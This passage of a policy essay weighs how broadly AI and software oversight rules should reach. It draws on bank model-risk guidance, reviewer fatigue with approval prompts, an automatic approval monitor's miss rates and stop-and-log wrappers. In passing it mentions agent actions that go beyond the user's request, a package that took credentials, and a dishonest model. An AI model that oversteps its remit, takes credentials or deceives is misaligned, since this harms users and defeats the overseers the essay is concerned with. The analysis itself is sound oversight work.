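US banking supervisors had no such exclusion for fifteen years. In their 2011 guidance, they told banks to test, document and monitor their models. They defined a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. Almost any spreadsheet with a forecast in it arguably fits that definition.

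Domino reports that many banks ended up with spreadsheets, rule engines and simple workflow tools in their model inventories, which became difficult to manage. Domino sells software for governing models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also calls the old definition of a model expansive and says it left banks uncertain.

Banks had reason to worry about spreadsheets. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's inquiry found that a new model for measuring the risk of these trades ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula was meant to divide a change in rates by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice as large. The error probably halved the estimated volatility and made the trades look safer than they were.

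Bank supervisors narrowed the definition of a model in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, limits the term to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic calculations, "such as those found within spreadsheets", and software that follows fixed rules without any statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies also dropped "mathematical" from the list of theories, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes. They removed an older test that required a model to have input, processing and reporting components, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

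JPMorgan's spreadsheets would probably still count because they applied statistical theory to estimate losses. The exclusion covers simple arithmetic, whatever software is used. This is better than exempting all spreadsheets, although banks can now dispute what counts as complex.

The narrower definition would work poorly for inheritance. It excludes both scripts because they follow fixed rules. The agencies also exclude generative and agentic AI, which they consider novel and fast-changing, and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. That rules out the distilled language model and the repair subagent. Of the five artifacts, only the spam classifier might remain, and it needs the requirements least.

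### Approvals that nobody reads

The hours in the earlier table are based on the possibly optimistic assumption that reviewers stay attentive however many harmless artifacts they see. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who has approved fifteen in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

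An experiment on visual search suggests how much this could matter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. In the invented example, about 2 percent of the artifacts flagged by the risk test are dangerous. If reviewers missed 30 percent of those, they would stop about 13 of the 20 dangerous artifacts, although the test had flagged 19. Reading code differs from searching a picture, so the real loss could be larger or smaller.

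Software can take over many of the approvals. Anthropic reported that the automatic approval system in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions and let through 17 percent of a small sample of 52 actions that went beyond the user's request. At those rates, the company in the example would have about 400 false alarms a day and miss three or four of its 20 dangerous artifacts.

A company can also ask people for fewer decisions, so that a request to publish a package does not arrive among forty requests to rename files. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If an AI system asks for approval only before actions like these, people see fewer requests, and a larger share of them deserve attention.

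### If the inherited duty is light

Defenders of broad rules can reply that false positives hardly matter if the inherited duty is light. Suppose every artifact only has to keep a log and stop when an operator tells it to. A standard wrapper could provide both, and if it took one second of computing per artifact, covering all 100,000 would use about 28 hours of computer time a day and no review time. Nobody would have to define "agent" or decide which artifacts were dangerous, so there would be no false negatives.

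Ordinary software often meets a requirement that describes a result, such as being stoppable, so the requirement mostly burdens the artifacts that don't yet meet it. The renaming script already complies, so covering it changes nothing, while the restart script would need a stop marker.

The Federal Reserve now takes a similar approach to unimportant models. If a bank decides that a model is immaterial because little depends on it, the bank may only need to identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it important. A false positive therefore creates little work, and the bank still keeps track of the model in case its use changes.

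The reply is persuasive for small programs, but a duty that is light for one program may not be light when the company has to meet it 100,000 times a day. If each covered artifact needed a form that took 58 minutes, the time the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed for a licence application, the forms for the 1,000 models and agents alone would take 967 hours a day. An automatic wrapper that broke one script in a thousand would leave staff with 100 scripts to repair every day. An attacker or a tired operator could also misuse a single command that can stop everything.

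Logs also protect nobody if people ignore them, as staff at Knight Capital ignored its automated emails. A company that keeps logs would still need software to pick out the few entries a person should read. That software would also make errors, but it would have better evidence to work from, because the log records what the artifact did.

Some harm also continues after an artifact is successfully stopped. Stopping the Mythos 5 package would not have returned the credentials it had taken, and switching off one copy of a distilled model does not stop a copy that someone has taken home. Stopping a dishonest model also does not make it honest. These artifacts need checks before release, which take more work, so it matters how many harmless artifacts the company also checks. If 200 of the 100,000 artifacts each day could spread outside the company or do irreversible damage, reviewing them at half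 an hour each would take 100 hours, a fifth of the time needed to review every model and agent.
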